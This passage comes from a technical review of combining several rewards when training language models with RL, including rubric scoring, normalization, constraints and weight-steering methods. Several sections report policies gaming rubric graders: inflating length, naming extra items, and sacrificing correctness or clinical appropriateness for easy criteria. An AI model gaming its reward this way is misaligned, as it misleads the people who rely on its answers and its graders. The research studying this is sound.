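Normalizing a reward divides it by its spread, which can amplify noise just as dividing by a small gain does. If half of 16 answers meet a criterion, normalization puts a gap of 2 between success and failure. If 15 meet it, the gap is 4.1. So if all 16 answers meet a criterion but the judge wrongly fails one, that error counts about twice as much as a real difference on a criterion that half the answers meet. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training agents, proves a related result, that the noise in an ordinary GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

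Weights don't reliably control influence in either method. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. The share of overlong answers barely changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose on AIME only at 0.25. The length reward was so much easier to earn that the policy maximised it at almost any weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lower weights led to steadily more overlong answers, as a developer would expect. This change also raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

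Under ordinary GRPO, a reward's weight can have no effect. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, point out that when no answer in a group is correct, the rewards take only two values, zero and the weight on the easier reward. Suppose two of eight wrong answers are short and earn a reward for brevity. Each gets an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity has a weight of 1 or 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the weight. Hard prompts produce many such groups, and those groups train the policy only for brevity.

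GDPO avoids this failure because it applies the weights after normalizing. But with equal weights, a policy can still abandon the harder reward even when the rewards are normalized separately. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with rewards for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens. With correctness as the only reward, pass@4, which usually means the share of problems solved in four attempts, was 0.48. With both rewards normalized separately, pass@4 was 0.15 and the average answer was nine tokens long.

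*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines the rewards before the policy update, so conflicting rewards can still interfere. *What Broke & Why* reports that four variants of GDPO all failed to beat a baseline that prioritized correctness, and blames the dilution of the correctness signal among the other rewards. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the log is better evidence that GDPO is hard to use than that it cannot work.

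Yuan and colleagues change the weights during training instead, raising them for attributes that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. They trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for accuracy, format and length. Its average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed equal weights, and 60.7% after training with changing weights. However, the format score was 70 with changing weights, compared with 94 with fixed weights. The method also works on top of GDPO. The method gives priority to whichever attribute is doing worst, which was accuracy in these tests. If the developer's least important attribute lagged furthest behind, the method would push the policy toward that attribute, unless the developer also set a prior weight for each attribute.

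## What policies learn when criteria are added up

Even with the right scales and weights, a weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria make up for low scores on others. An answer to the bicarbonate question can miss the correct dose and still earn most of the reward. Training on this grading error affects every later answer, because the policy moves toward whatever earns the most reward for the least change.

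*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, explains which criteria those are. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i, and W is the total weight, a weighted sum gives:

expected reward = Σᵢ (wᵢ / W) × pᵢ

Raising any pᵢ by 0.1 adds 0.1 × wᵢ / W to the reward, however hard the improvement is. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to correctly judging how urgently a patient needs care and to reminding the patient to drink water. Equal gains on the two criteria add the same reward, but the policy can already write the reminder and only has to do it more often. Judging urgency takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks.

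GRPO adds to the imbalance because it learns only from differences within a group of answers. If the policy includes the reminder 30% of the time, 94% of eight-answer groups will have at least one answer that contains it. If it judges the urgency correctly 2% of the time, only 15% of groups will have at least one answer that does so. The other 85% provide no signal about urgency.

Before training anything, the researchers checked the argument by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming one more concrete item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. An answer could therefore omit its most important advice, name one extra item and score about six points higher.

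### Higher coverage and worse answers

The team then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using a weighted sum as the reward and ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. Results are averages over three training runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did no judging during training, graded the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician consensus criteria held out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

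With the 4B model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the team repeated the 4B runs and saved more checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

Average answer length grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. The trained policy replied to the prompt "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters. This answer failed both physician criteria that apply to the prompt, one of which rules out an emergency referral so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

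The direction of this result is more certain than its size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians almost as closely as physicians agree with each other (a balanced F1 score of 0.62 against 0.65). But Doubao-lite, a relative of the training judge, put the loss of appropriateness at 8.2 points instead of 28.1. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 66% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%.

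### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, the method the team proposes, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer satisfies all of it. Let qᵢ be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a penalized fault, and 0 otherwise. For a group k:

group score = product of qᵢ over the criteria in group k

group weight Wₖ = sum of |wᵢ| over the same criteria

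reward = Σₖ Wₖ × (group score) / Σₖ Wₖ

If the criteria are independent, raising pᵢ by a small amount now raises the expected reward by that amount times

(Wₖ / W) × product of the other probabilities in the group

Suppose a group has 40% of the rubric's weight and four equally weighted criteria. The policy judges urgency correctly with probability 0.2 and meets each of the other three criteria with probability 0.5. Under a weighted sum, raising any of the four probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the reward. Under the group rule, the same increase adds 0.005 for urgency and 0.002 for each of the others. Within a group, the policy therefore gains the most reward by improving on the criterion it is least likely to meet. All the gains are smaller than under the weighted sum, so the training signal can be weaker.

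In one ProRubric example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts the original rubric's 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes the groups once, before training. During training, the judge reads each group's description and returns one verdict per group.

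Each description ends with a failure clause, which names a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. For instance, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The clauses are included because grouping alone covers only the faults that some criterion mentions. In the editing test, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the weighted sum by 0.3 points but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8.

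High scores in some groups can still make up for failure in another. An answer that tells the car accident patient to wait a few days loses 59 of the 233 points but can still earn the other 75%. The list of possible causes has the most weight of any group, because group weights are sums over the original criteria. In the editing test, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric, and by 0.8 when the team grouped the original criteria without rewriting them. Grouping mainly removed the reward for naming an item, which was 7.3 points under the sum and zero under the grouped criteria.

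The team trained the 4B model on many versions of the medical reward:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
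| Same criteria, whole-rubric scoring | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus an appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Changing the weights recovered nothing, although the team tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests. Halving the length limit also did little, but this is weaker evidence because those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Length isn't the whole explanation, since ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored ten points higher.

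The evidence for ProRubric is weaker than the evidence against the weighted sum. Whole-rubric scoring did equally well without rewriting, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the final answers. When GPT-5.6-luna graded appropriateness instead, the weighted sum scored 14.4, ProRubric 20.3, whole-rubric scoring 21.6 and the grouped original criteria 22.4. The untrained model scored 33.7.

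Strictness doesn't seem to be what matters either. A version of ProRubric with four levels of credit per group of criteria scored 36.3. Putting all the criteria into one group gave 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5, and in about two-thirds of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them.

### The gap to the untrained model

Every reward in the table made the policy's answers less appropriate than before training. ProRubric still rewards added material whenever it helps to complete another group, and the trained policy's answers are still three times as long as the untrained model's. In comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model about two times out of three, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 80% of the time.

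A KL penalty closes much of the gap. At the strongest setting (0.04), appropriateness was 49.3 with the weighted sum and 53.6 with ProRubric, but coverage was only 28.4 with either, so the policies had learned little. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by preventing learning. But in their results for ProRubric at a milder setting (0.01), appropriateness was 48.0 and coverage 30.5, so the policy kept almost half of its coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness instead of 17. The weighted sum scored lower on both at that setting, with 27.9 and 27.7.

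Ordinary fine-tuning did better still in medicine. The team trained the model to imitate RubricHub's released answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples on the rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's score, and the HealthBench coverage score matched ProRubric's. Choosing the best of six answers by rubric score seems safe, and the damage appears when a policy optimizes against the rubric for hundreds of steps. On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, however, the fine-tuned 8B model lost 12 points, while the weighted sum and ProRubric each gained about seven.

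### Results outside medicine

For other domains, the team scored answers on four general criteria: addressing the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out useless or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model on 200 prompts per domain. The last two columns come from the editing test and show how much additions to an answer raised its weighted sum.

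| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The share of answers free of useless or repeated material fell most in medicine, where the policy could gain the most reward by naming things and by adding correct material that nobody had requested. In science, the share fell by about 35 points. Science criteria are harder to satisfy by naming things (one, for example, requires deriving a threshold energy), but the policy could still earn more reward by adding correct, unrequested material.

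The writing results don't fit the explanation. The weighted sum rewarded extra material nearly as much in writing as in medicine, yet the answers improved, and both judges preferred the trained policy in almost every comparison. The researchers don't settle on a reason. Perhaps writing tasks call for longer answers, and the untrained model had the most room to improve on them. The domains also differ in their rubrics, with about 7.5 criteria per prompt in science and around 30 in the others, so the study can't separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

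The loss in science is also debatable. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed completeness and focus differently.

Across seven benchmarks in the four domains, the 4B model averaged 39.2 before training, 45.6 with the weighted sum and 46.9 with ProRubric. The 8B model averaged 44.0, 50.4 and 52.2. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a test that rewards exhaustive coverage of a research topic.

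### Added-up criteria or missing ones

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar reversal and suspected that the rubrics omitted important faults. Their evidence was only correlational, and they called for experiments that change the rubric. The ProRubric team ran two kinds of experiment that help to compare the explanations.

Regrouping the same criteria, which changes only the combination rule, recovered 8.9 points. The other experiment kept the weighted sum but added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. That recovered 8.2 points. Using both ProRubric's groups and the extra criterion recovered 17.1 points. The two gains are about equal and nearly additive, so both the combination rule and the missing criterion contribute to the loss, and together they account for about 60% of it.

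Both estimates have problems. The added criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria measure, which probably makes it look more effective than a typical missing criterion. The training judge also applied it badly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the judge's rejections of answers that only had extra detail and found two-thirds of them unwarranted. Whole-rubric scoring changes more than the combination rule, because a judge giving a single rating can count faults that the rubric leaves out, so the grouped original criteria are the cleaner test.

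Misjudged criteria probably contribute as well. On the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite credited but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 27.5% of all positive physician criteria. After training on the weighted sum, this share rose to about 45%. A long answer that mentions the right decision somewhere may satisfy a lenient judge but not a strict one.

### Credit without its prerequisite

Some criteria make sense only if the answer has met another one. For example, a patient whose potassium test result is 3.9, which is normal, asks whether low potassium explains their leg cramps. One criterion requires the answer to explain that 3.9 is normal, and another requires it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the cause. An answer that wrongly calls 3.9 low but still reaches the right conclusion does so by accident, yet a weighted sum gives it credit for the conclusion.

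*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* addresses this problem, which occurs when a criterion adds a reward or penalty although the condition that justifies it is absent. For example, a penalty for leaving out a medical disclaimer should apply mainly to answers that give medical advice.

The paper's method, GEAR, has a language model read each prompt and rubric before training and mark which criteria depend on which. The judge then estimates the probability that the answer meets each criterion, and GEAR lowers the estimate for a dependent criterion (the child) when its prerequisite (the parent) looks unmet:

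adjusted child = child × (parent + (1 − parent) × retention)

Retention is the share of the child's credit that is kept if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the parent determines whether the child applies. A child with several parents has a separate retention factor for each. GEAR processes parents before children and uses each parent's adjusted value.

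Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.1 to the explanation that 3.9 is normal and 0.9 to the conclusion, and the explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion. The adjusted value for the conclusion is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.9 × 0.28, or about 0.25, instead of the 0.9 that a weighted sum would use. With equal weights, the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.18. For an answer with 0.9 on both criteria, it falls only from 0.90 to 0.86.

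The researchers trained two policies with GRPO on HealthBench, WritingBench and PLawBench, a set of legal cases. Qwen3-8B judged the answers during training, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the results. They also tested hard gating, which uses the same dependencies but removes the child's credit entirely when the parent fails. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs:

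| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The standard deviations were below one point, so the differences are reliable for these policies. GEAR still beat the weighted sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points under each benchmark's own grading method. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 73% of the pairs where they had a preference.

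The dependencies have to be correct. When the researchers rearranged them at random, the average score was 0.8 points below that of the weighted sum. In another test, they kept the weighted sum but wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depended on it. The average score was 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original wording and 73.3 for GEAR, so clearer criteria alone achieved more than half of the gain.

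GEAR only limits compensation between criteria that depend on each other. A reminder to drink water has no prerequisite, so a policy that misjudges the urgency can still earn points for the reminder. GEAR also can't add a missing criterion, and nobody measured how many real dependencies the language model failed to mark.

### Why strict rules helped in one study and hurt in the other

Hard gating scored lower than a plain sum in the GEAR experiments, whereas ProRubric gained from requiring every criterion in a group to be met. ProRubric's rule is stricter on paper, because the whole group loses credit if one criterion fails. Gating removes a child criterion's credit when its parent fails but doesn't affect the parent's credit.

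In practice the gate was harsher because a formula applied it to separate verdicts from a small judge. If a judge is right on 90% of separate verdicts, an answer that meets eight criteria gets all eight verdicts right only 43% of the time. ProRubric's judge reads the group and returns one verdict, which gives it one chance of error instead of eight and lets it disregard a trivial omission. The GEAR researchers had people label cases in which an answer met both a criterion and its prerequisite. A perfect gate would keep all the credit in these cases, but hard gating kept 23% and GEAR kept 65%. Hard gating probably lost credit because of errors about other prerequisites in the same chain.

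The two studies also measured different things. GEAR's policies were trained on 4,500 HealthBench conversations, each with its own rubric, and tested on 500 others, so their score corresponds to what the ProRubric team calls coverage. On coverage, grouping the original criteria gained only 1.7 points over the weighted sum, which is close to the variation between runs. The 8.9-point gain was in appropriateness on held-out criteria, which the GEAR study didn't report. Hard gating might have improved appropriateness too, or left it as low as the weighted sum did.

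Compensation was probably less of a problem in the GEAR experiments to begin with. HealthBench rubrics average 11.5 criteria, and almost a quarter of their weight is on things a response should avoid. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 30 criteria, nearly all positive, which leaves a policy many more easy points to collect. Neither team has compared the two methods directly by training with both on the same rubrics and the same judge.

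### Stopping each reward at a target

Policies can also make up for a low score on one general attribute with a high score on another. An attribute with a continuous score has no natural ceiling, so a policy can keep raising the score on the easier attribute long after its responses have stopped improving on that attribute. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, was the first to study overoptimization when a reward combines several reward models.

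Their policy was GPT-2, trained to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the line's wording overlapped with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as a substitute for human ratings. When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The researchers call this turning point the reward's proxy point.

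The researchers fitted a surface to the evaluation scores as a function of both rewards, and its peak was not at the turning points found for each reward separately. They attribute this shift to the correlation between the rewards. A developer who finds a safe level for each reward separately may therefore get the wrong levels for the combination, and training with the separately estimated points did give worse results.

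Their best method uses the joint proxy points as targets θᵢ:

minimise the KL divergence from the original model, subject to average reward i = θᵢ for every i

As in Safe RLHF, each reward has a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training. The multiplier is positive while the reward is below its target and can turn negative when the reward is above it, so overshooting on one reward no longer makes up for a shortfall on another. This applies to average rewards, so a single answer can still trade one reward for another.

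This method reached a higher final evaluation score than PPO with the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results. Finding the targets requires several training runs and regular access to the true measure of quality, although a variant found them within a single run. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only two rewards on one small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model and used it as a baseline.

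### Easy objectives and hard ones

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining objectives on newer models, including a Lagrangian method and a smoothed version of the minimum rule. Cross-objective interference is their name for training that improves some objectives while others get worse. They derived a formula for when this happens. For a small training step of size η:

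change in objective m ≈ η × covariance(score on m, combined reward)

The covariance is over the policy's own answers to the same prompt. An objective improves if answers with high combined rewards also tend to score well on it, and declines if they tend to score badly.

Suppose a policy answers a mathematics problem with a worked solution half the time and a short guess the other half. The solution scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity, and the guess scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1.0 for brevity, so the guess has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.0. The covariance between accuracy and the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.04, so training lowers average accuracy. After five steps with η = 1, the policy guesses 88% of the time, and its average accuracy has fallen from 0.60 to 0.45. A policy could learn to be both accurate and brief, but this one doesn't currently write any answers that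 are both.

In the main experiments, Lu and Jiang trained small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with an accuracy of 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward and 0.359 with an equal-weighted sum of all three. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen 0.06 from its peak in the first run and 0.14 in the second. In programming, the share of programs that passed their tests also fell, from 0.565 to 0.424, as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries of news articles shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their coverage of the article collapsed.

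Interference depended more on the model than on the combination rule. It appeared in 18 of 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models, with nearly every method, but on Qwen3-1.7B only the weighted sum caused it. Among larger models, accuracy fell from its peak on Qwen2.5-7B but kept improving on Qwen3-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Lagrangian method ended with slightly higher accuracy than most of the others. It still lost at least 0.10 from its peak, and its answers were several times as long.

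The covariance formula explains only some of these declines. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and did decline. In the mathematics runs, accuracy had a negative covariance on fewer than 1% of prompts and still fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the formula describes only a single small step. But small steps that each raise accuracy can't add up to a fall, so the cause must be something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that a network shares its parameters across prompts, so an update that helps on one prompt can harm performance on another.

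The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance falls below a target and never lowers it. At the highest target tested, final accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while the brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. At the targets that worked, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. At the highest target, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight. This amounts to a schedule of rising weight on the hard objective, and a developer would need to know in advance which objective that is. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarization, which happened before the weights could increase enough.

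## Changing the weights after training

Training fixes a policy's balance between attributes, so each new weighting normally requires another training run. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter policy separately for five weightings of two attributes took 1,477 GPU hours.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reach a new weighting without training again. They compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Hypervolume, a common summary of the front, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies matches or beats. It grows when the policies get better and when they cover a wider range of trade-offs between attributes.

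### Averaging parameters

The simplest method is to train one policy for each attribute and average their parameters. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, do this with the user's weights λᵢ:

θ(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ

Here θᵢ denotes the parameters of the policy trained only on attribute i. For two attributes, two training runs are enough to produce a policy for any weighting, and the averaged policy takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

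A neural network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so there is no guarantee that the average of two good policies is any good. Rame and colleagues rely on a hypothesis about the average reward Rₖ on each attribute k:

Rₖ(Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ Rₖ(θᵢ)

The right-hand side is the average result of sending each prompt to one of the original policies, chosen at random with probabilities λᵢ. The hypothesis is that the averaged policy does at least as well as this random choice on every attribute. This tends to hold when all the policies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it, and it fails for networks trained from scratch.

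The averaged policies beat the lottery on summarization, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. Rame and colleagues also compared them with policies retrained at each weighting, using the area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for retraining. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for retraining. Yang and colleagues found that retraining consistently did better on dialogue. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, give a theoretical reason to expect a gap, which is that the best policy for a given weighting need not be among the averages.

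### Combining predictions

Shi and colleagues combine the policies' predictions instead of their parameters. Under the standard objective, the ideal policy for attribute i multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(rᵢ/β). If a developer raises each policy's probability for an answer to the power of its weight wᵢ and multiplies the results, the exponents add up to Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ/β. With weights that sum to one, that is exactly the ideal policy for the weighted sum. The method applies this to one token at a time:

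next token = the token with the highest Πᵢ πᵢ(token)^wᵢ

The identity holds for whole answers, so choosing token by token is an approximation. Suppose the helpful policy gives the opening word "First" a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the harmless policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, "Sorry" has the higher combined score, 0.42 against 0.28. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, "First" has the higher score, 0.43 against 0.31. The first word largely commits the answer to helping or refusing, so a small change in the weights can switch the answer between the two without producing a partly helpful answer in between.

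With three equally weighted attributes, the method achieved 12.8% more total reward than averaging parameters. It also accepts negative weights, which averaging doesn't handle. However, it has to run every policy at once.

GenARM, from Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, needs no separate policies. It keeps one language model frozen and steers it with reward models while it writes. An ordinary reward model scores finished answers and is unreliable on half-written ones. Xu and colleagues therefore built the reward model as a language model in its own right, so that its reward is a sum over tokens:

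r(x, y) = Σₜ log πᵣ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

They trained it on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, one reward model for each attribute. With αᵢ as the user's weight on attribute i, the next token then has this probability:

P(token) ∝ π_base(token) × Πᵢ πᵢ(token)^(αᵢ/β)

Requiring this form loses little, because any reward function can be rewritten as a log probability plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term doesn't affect comparisons between answers.

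When GPT-4 graded responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM reached a better Pareto front than parameter averaging and about the same front as retraining. Reward models with 7 billion parameters also steered a 65-billion-parameter model that the team lacked the resources to train. In one example, a user asks how to post a tweet that appears to come from the president. A policy trained on helpfulness suggested using the president's profile photo, and one trained on harmlessness only warned against the idea. GenARM with equal weights advised against impersonation and proposed a parody account. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how often GenARM combines the two objectives this way.

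### Putting the balance in the prompt

Another approach is to train a single policy that reads the desired balance from its prompt. Yang and colleagues scored every training answer with reward models, wrote the scores into the prompt, and fine-tuned the policy to reproduce the answer. SteerLM works similarly, but Rewards-in-Context also converts a user's weights into target scores. With N attributes, the rule is:

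target for attribute i = highest score in the data, if wᵢ ≥ 1/N

target for attribute i = lowest + N × wᵢ × (highest − lowest), otherwise

A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness a weight of 0.3 is asking for the highest helpfulness score and a harmlessness score 60% of the way up the range. Few training answers come close to such targets. The team therefore had the policy write new answers aimed at high targets, discarded those below the 70th percentile on every attribute, and trained on the rest.

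The whole process took at most 153 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to retrain for five weightings, and gave a better Pareto front than either retraining or averaging. On Reddit summaries, part of the advantage probably came from the fact that both rival methods started with a fine-tuned model that had already lost some faithfulness to the source text.

MOC, the method that He, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *One Model for All*, puts the weights themselves in the prompt and trains with reinforcement learning. For a weighting p, the policy maximises:

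c₁ × Σᵢ pᵢ Jᵢ − c₂ × max(0, D − 0.1)

Jᵢ is the usual PPO objective for attribute i, and D is the mean squared gap between the policy's rescaled average rewards and the weights. At each step, the algorithm chooses c₁ and c₂ to find an update that improves both parts if one exists.

Much of the control over the balance of rewards comes from the penalty on D. He and colleagues measured this control with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when ranking the outcomes by their balance of rewards matches ranking them by weight, and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Without the penalty, tau fell from 0.96 to 0.56. But the penalty also treats a weight as a target score. After rescaling, an average answer scores 1, so a weight of 0.1 on harmlessness corresponds to a score 1.8 standard deviations below average. Taken literally, this target discourages harmlessness even where more of it wouldn't reduce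 helpfulness. Someone who gives an attribute a low weight usually wouldn't sacrifice much for it, but doesn't necessarily want less of it.

For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.7 for Rewards-in-Context. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the figures were 10.2 and 9.3.

### Experts for different weightings

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, start from existing policies, each trained on one attribute. They compress what each policy learned into a small add-on to the original model, called an adapter, and combine the adapters in every layer:

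output = Wx + Σᵢ ωᵢ BᵢAᵢx

Here x is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, and BᵢAᵢ is the adapter for expert i. Mixing single-attribute experts in fixed proportions may work poorly at intermediate weightings, so the team also built experts for mixed weightings by merging existing policies. Small routers set each ωᵢ according to the input, and they are the only parts that need training. Each router specialises in one weighting, and the system blends the routers nearest to the weighting the user requests.

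In seven two-attribute tests, this method beat averaged parameters and combined predictions at every weighting, and it beat Rewards-in-Context in five. In an ablation, one extra merged expert helped a lot near its own weighting, but performance fell elsewhere until the team added a router.

### What unseen weightings test

Averaging, combining predictions and GenARM don't train on mixed weightings, so every intermediate weighting is new to them. He and colleagues tested MOC, a policy that did train on mixtures, on four groups of random weightings absent from its training. MOC had a higher hypervolume than Rewards-in-Context in all eight comparisons, and its rewards followed the order of the weights exactly.

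This is an easy test, which He and colleagues describe as interpolation. Training used weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the random test weights were whole percentages, so none was more than 0.05 from a trained weight. Every valid weighting falls within the trained range because training included the extremes.

Changing the weights also doesn't test compositional generalization, which concerns new combinations of qualities. Moving the weight on harmlessness from 0.3 to 0.37 only changes how much a familiar score counts. Most of these experiments evaluated the policy with the same reward models that trained it. If the harmlessness model scored an unfamiliar mixture of qualities too highly, the error would count as success, and the Pareto front would look just as smooth.

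Li and colleagues went a little further by testing on two datasets that no method had trained on, and their method ranked first in 11 of 14 evaluations. The attributes, however, were still helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can't select

Most of these methods are designed to approximate the policy that training on a weighted sum would have produced, so they share its limits. Suppose a policy can give three answers, with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two attributes. If the attributes have weights w and 1 − w, the answers' weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two sums is always at least 0.5, so no choice of w gives the third answer the highest sum.

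The car theft example came close to this. Answer B, the general explanation, wins in only a narrow range of weights because its safety score of 0.70 is barely above the straight line between A and C, which passes through 0.696 at B's level of helpfulness. If B had scored 0.69 for safety, no weighting would have selected it.

This limit disappears in expected reward if the policy can randomize. A policy that gives each of the first two answers half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third answer on both attributes. More generally, randomizing makes the set of achievable average rewards convex, so every Pareto-optimal average is optimal for some weighting.

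It can still be hard to reach the balance a user wants. With equal weights, always giving the first answer, always giving the second, and any mixture of the two all average 0.5, so the weighted sum doesn't favor an even mix. In a simple game used by He and colleagues, a fisherman collects about 100 items however he divides his time between fishing and gathering wood. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, gathering only wood scores 60 and an even split scores 50. PPO trained on weighted sums let one activity dominate.

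A KL penalty makes such jumps more gradual. If the original policy gives the three answers equally often, β = 0.1, and the weights are equal, the ideal trained policy gives each of the first two answers 38% of the time and the third 23%. But no weighting makes the third answer the most common.

Randomizing doesn't help much when every answer has to be balanced. A policy that gives half its users full instructions for stealing a car and the other half a bare refusal is balanced on average, but no user gets a balanced answer. Safe RLHF has the same weakness because it limits average cost. Scoring each answer by its worst attribute avoids this, since the three answers then get 0, 0 and 0.45.

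The same rule doesn't help if it applies to averages. Li and colleagues trained their routers to raise the worst average reward:

maximise minᵢ λᵢ (Rᵢ − zᵢ)

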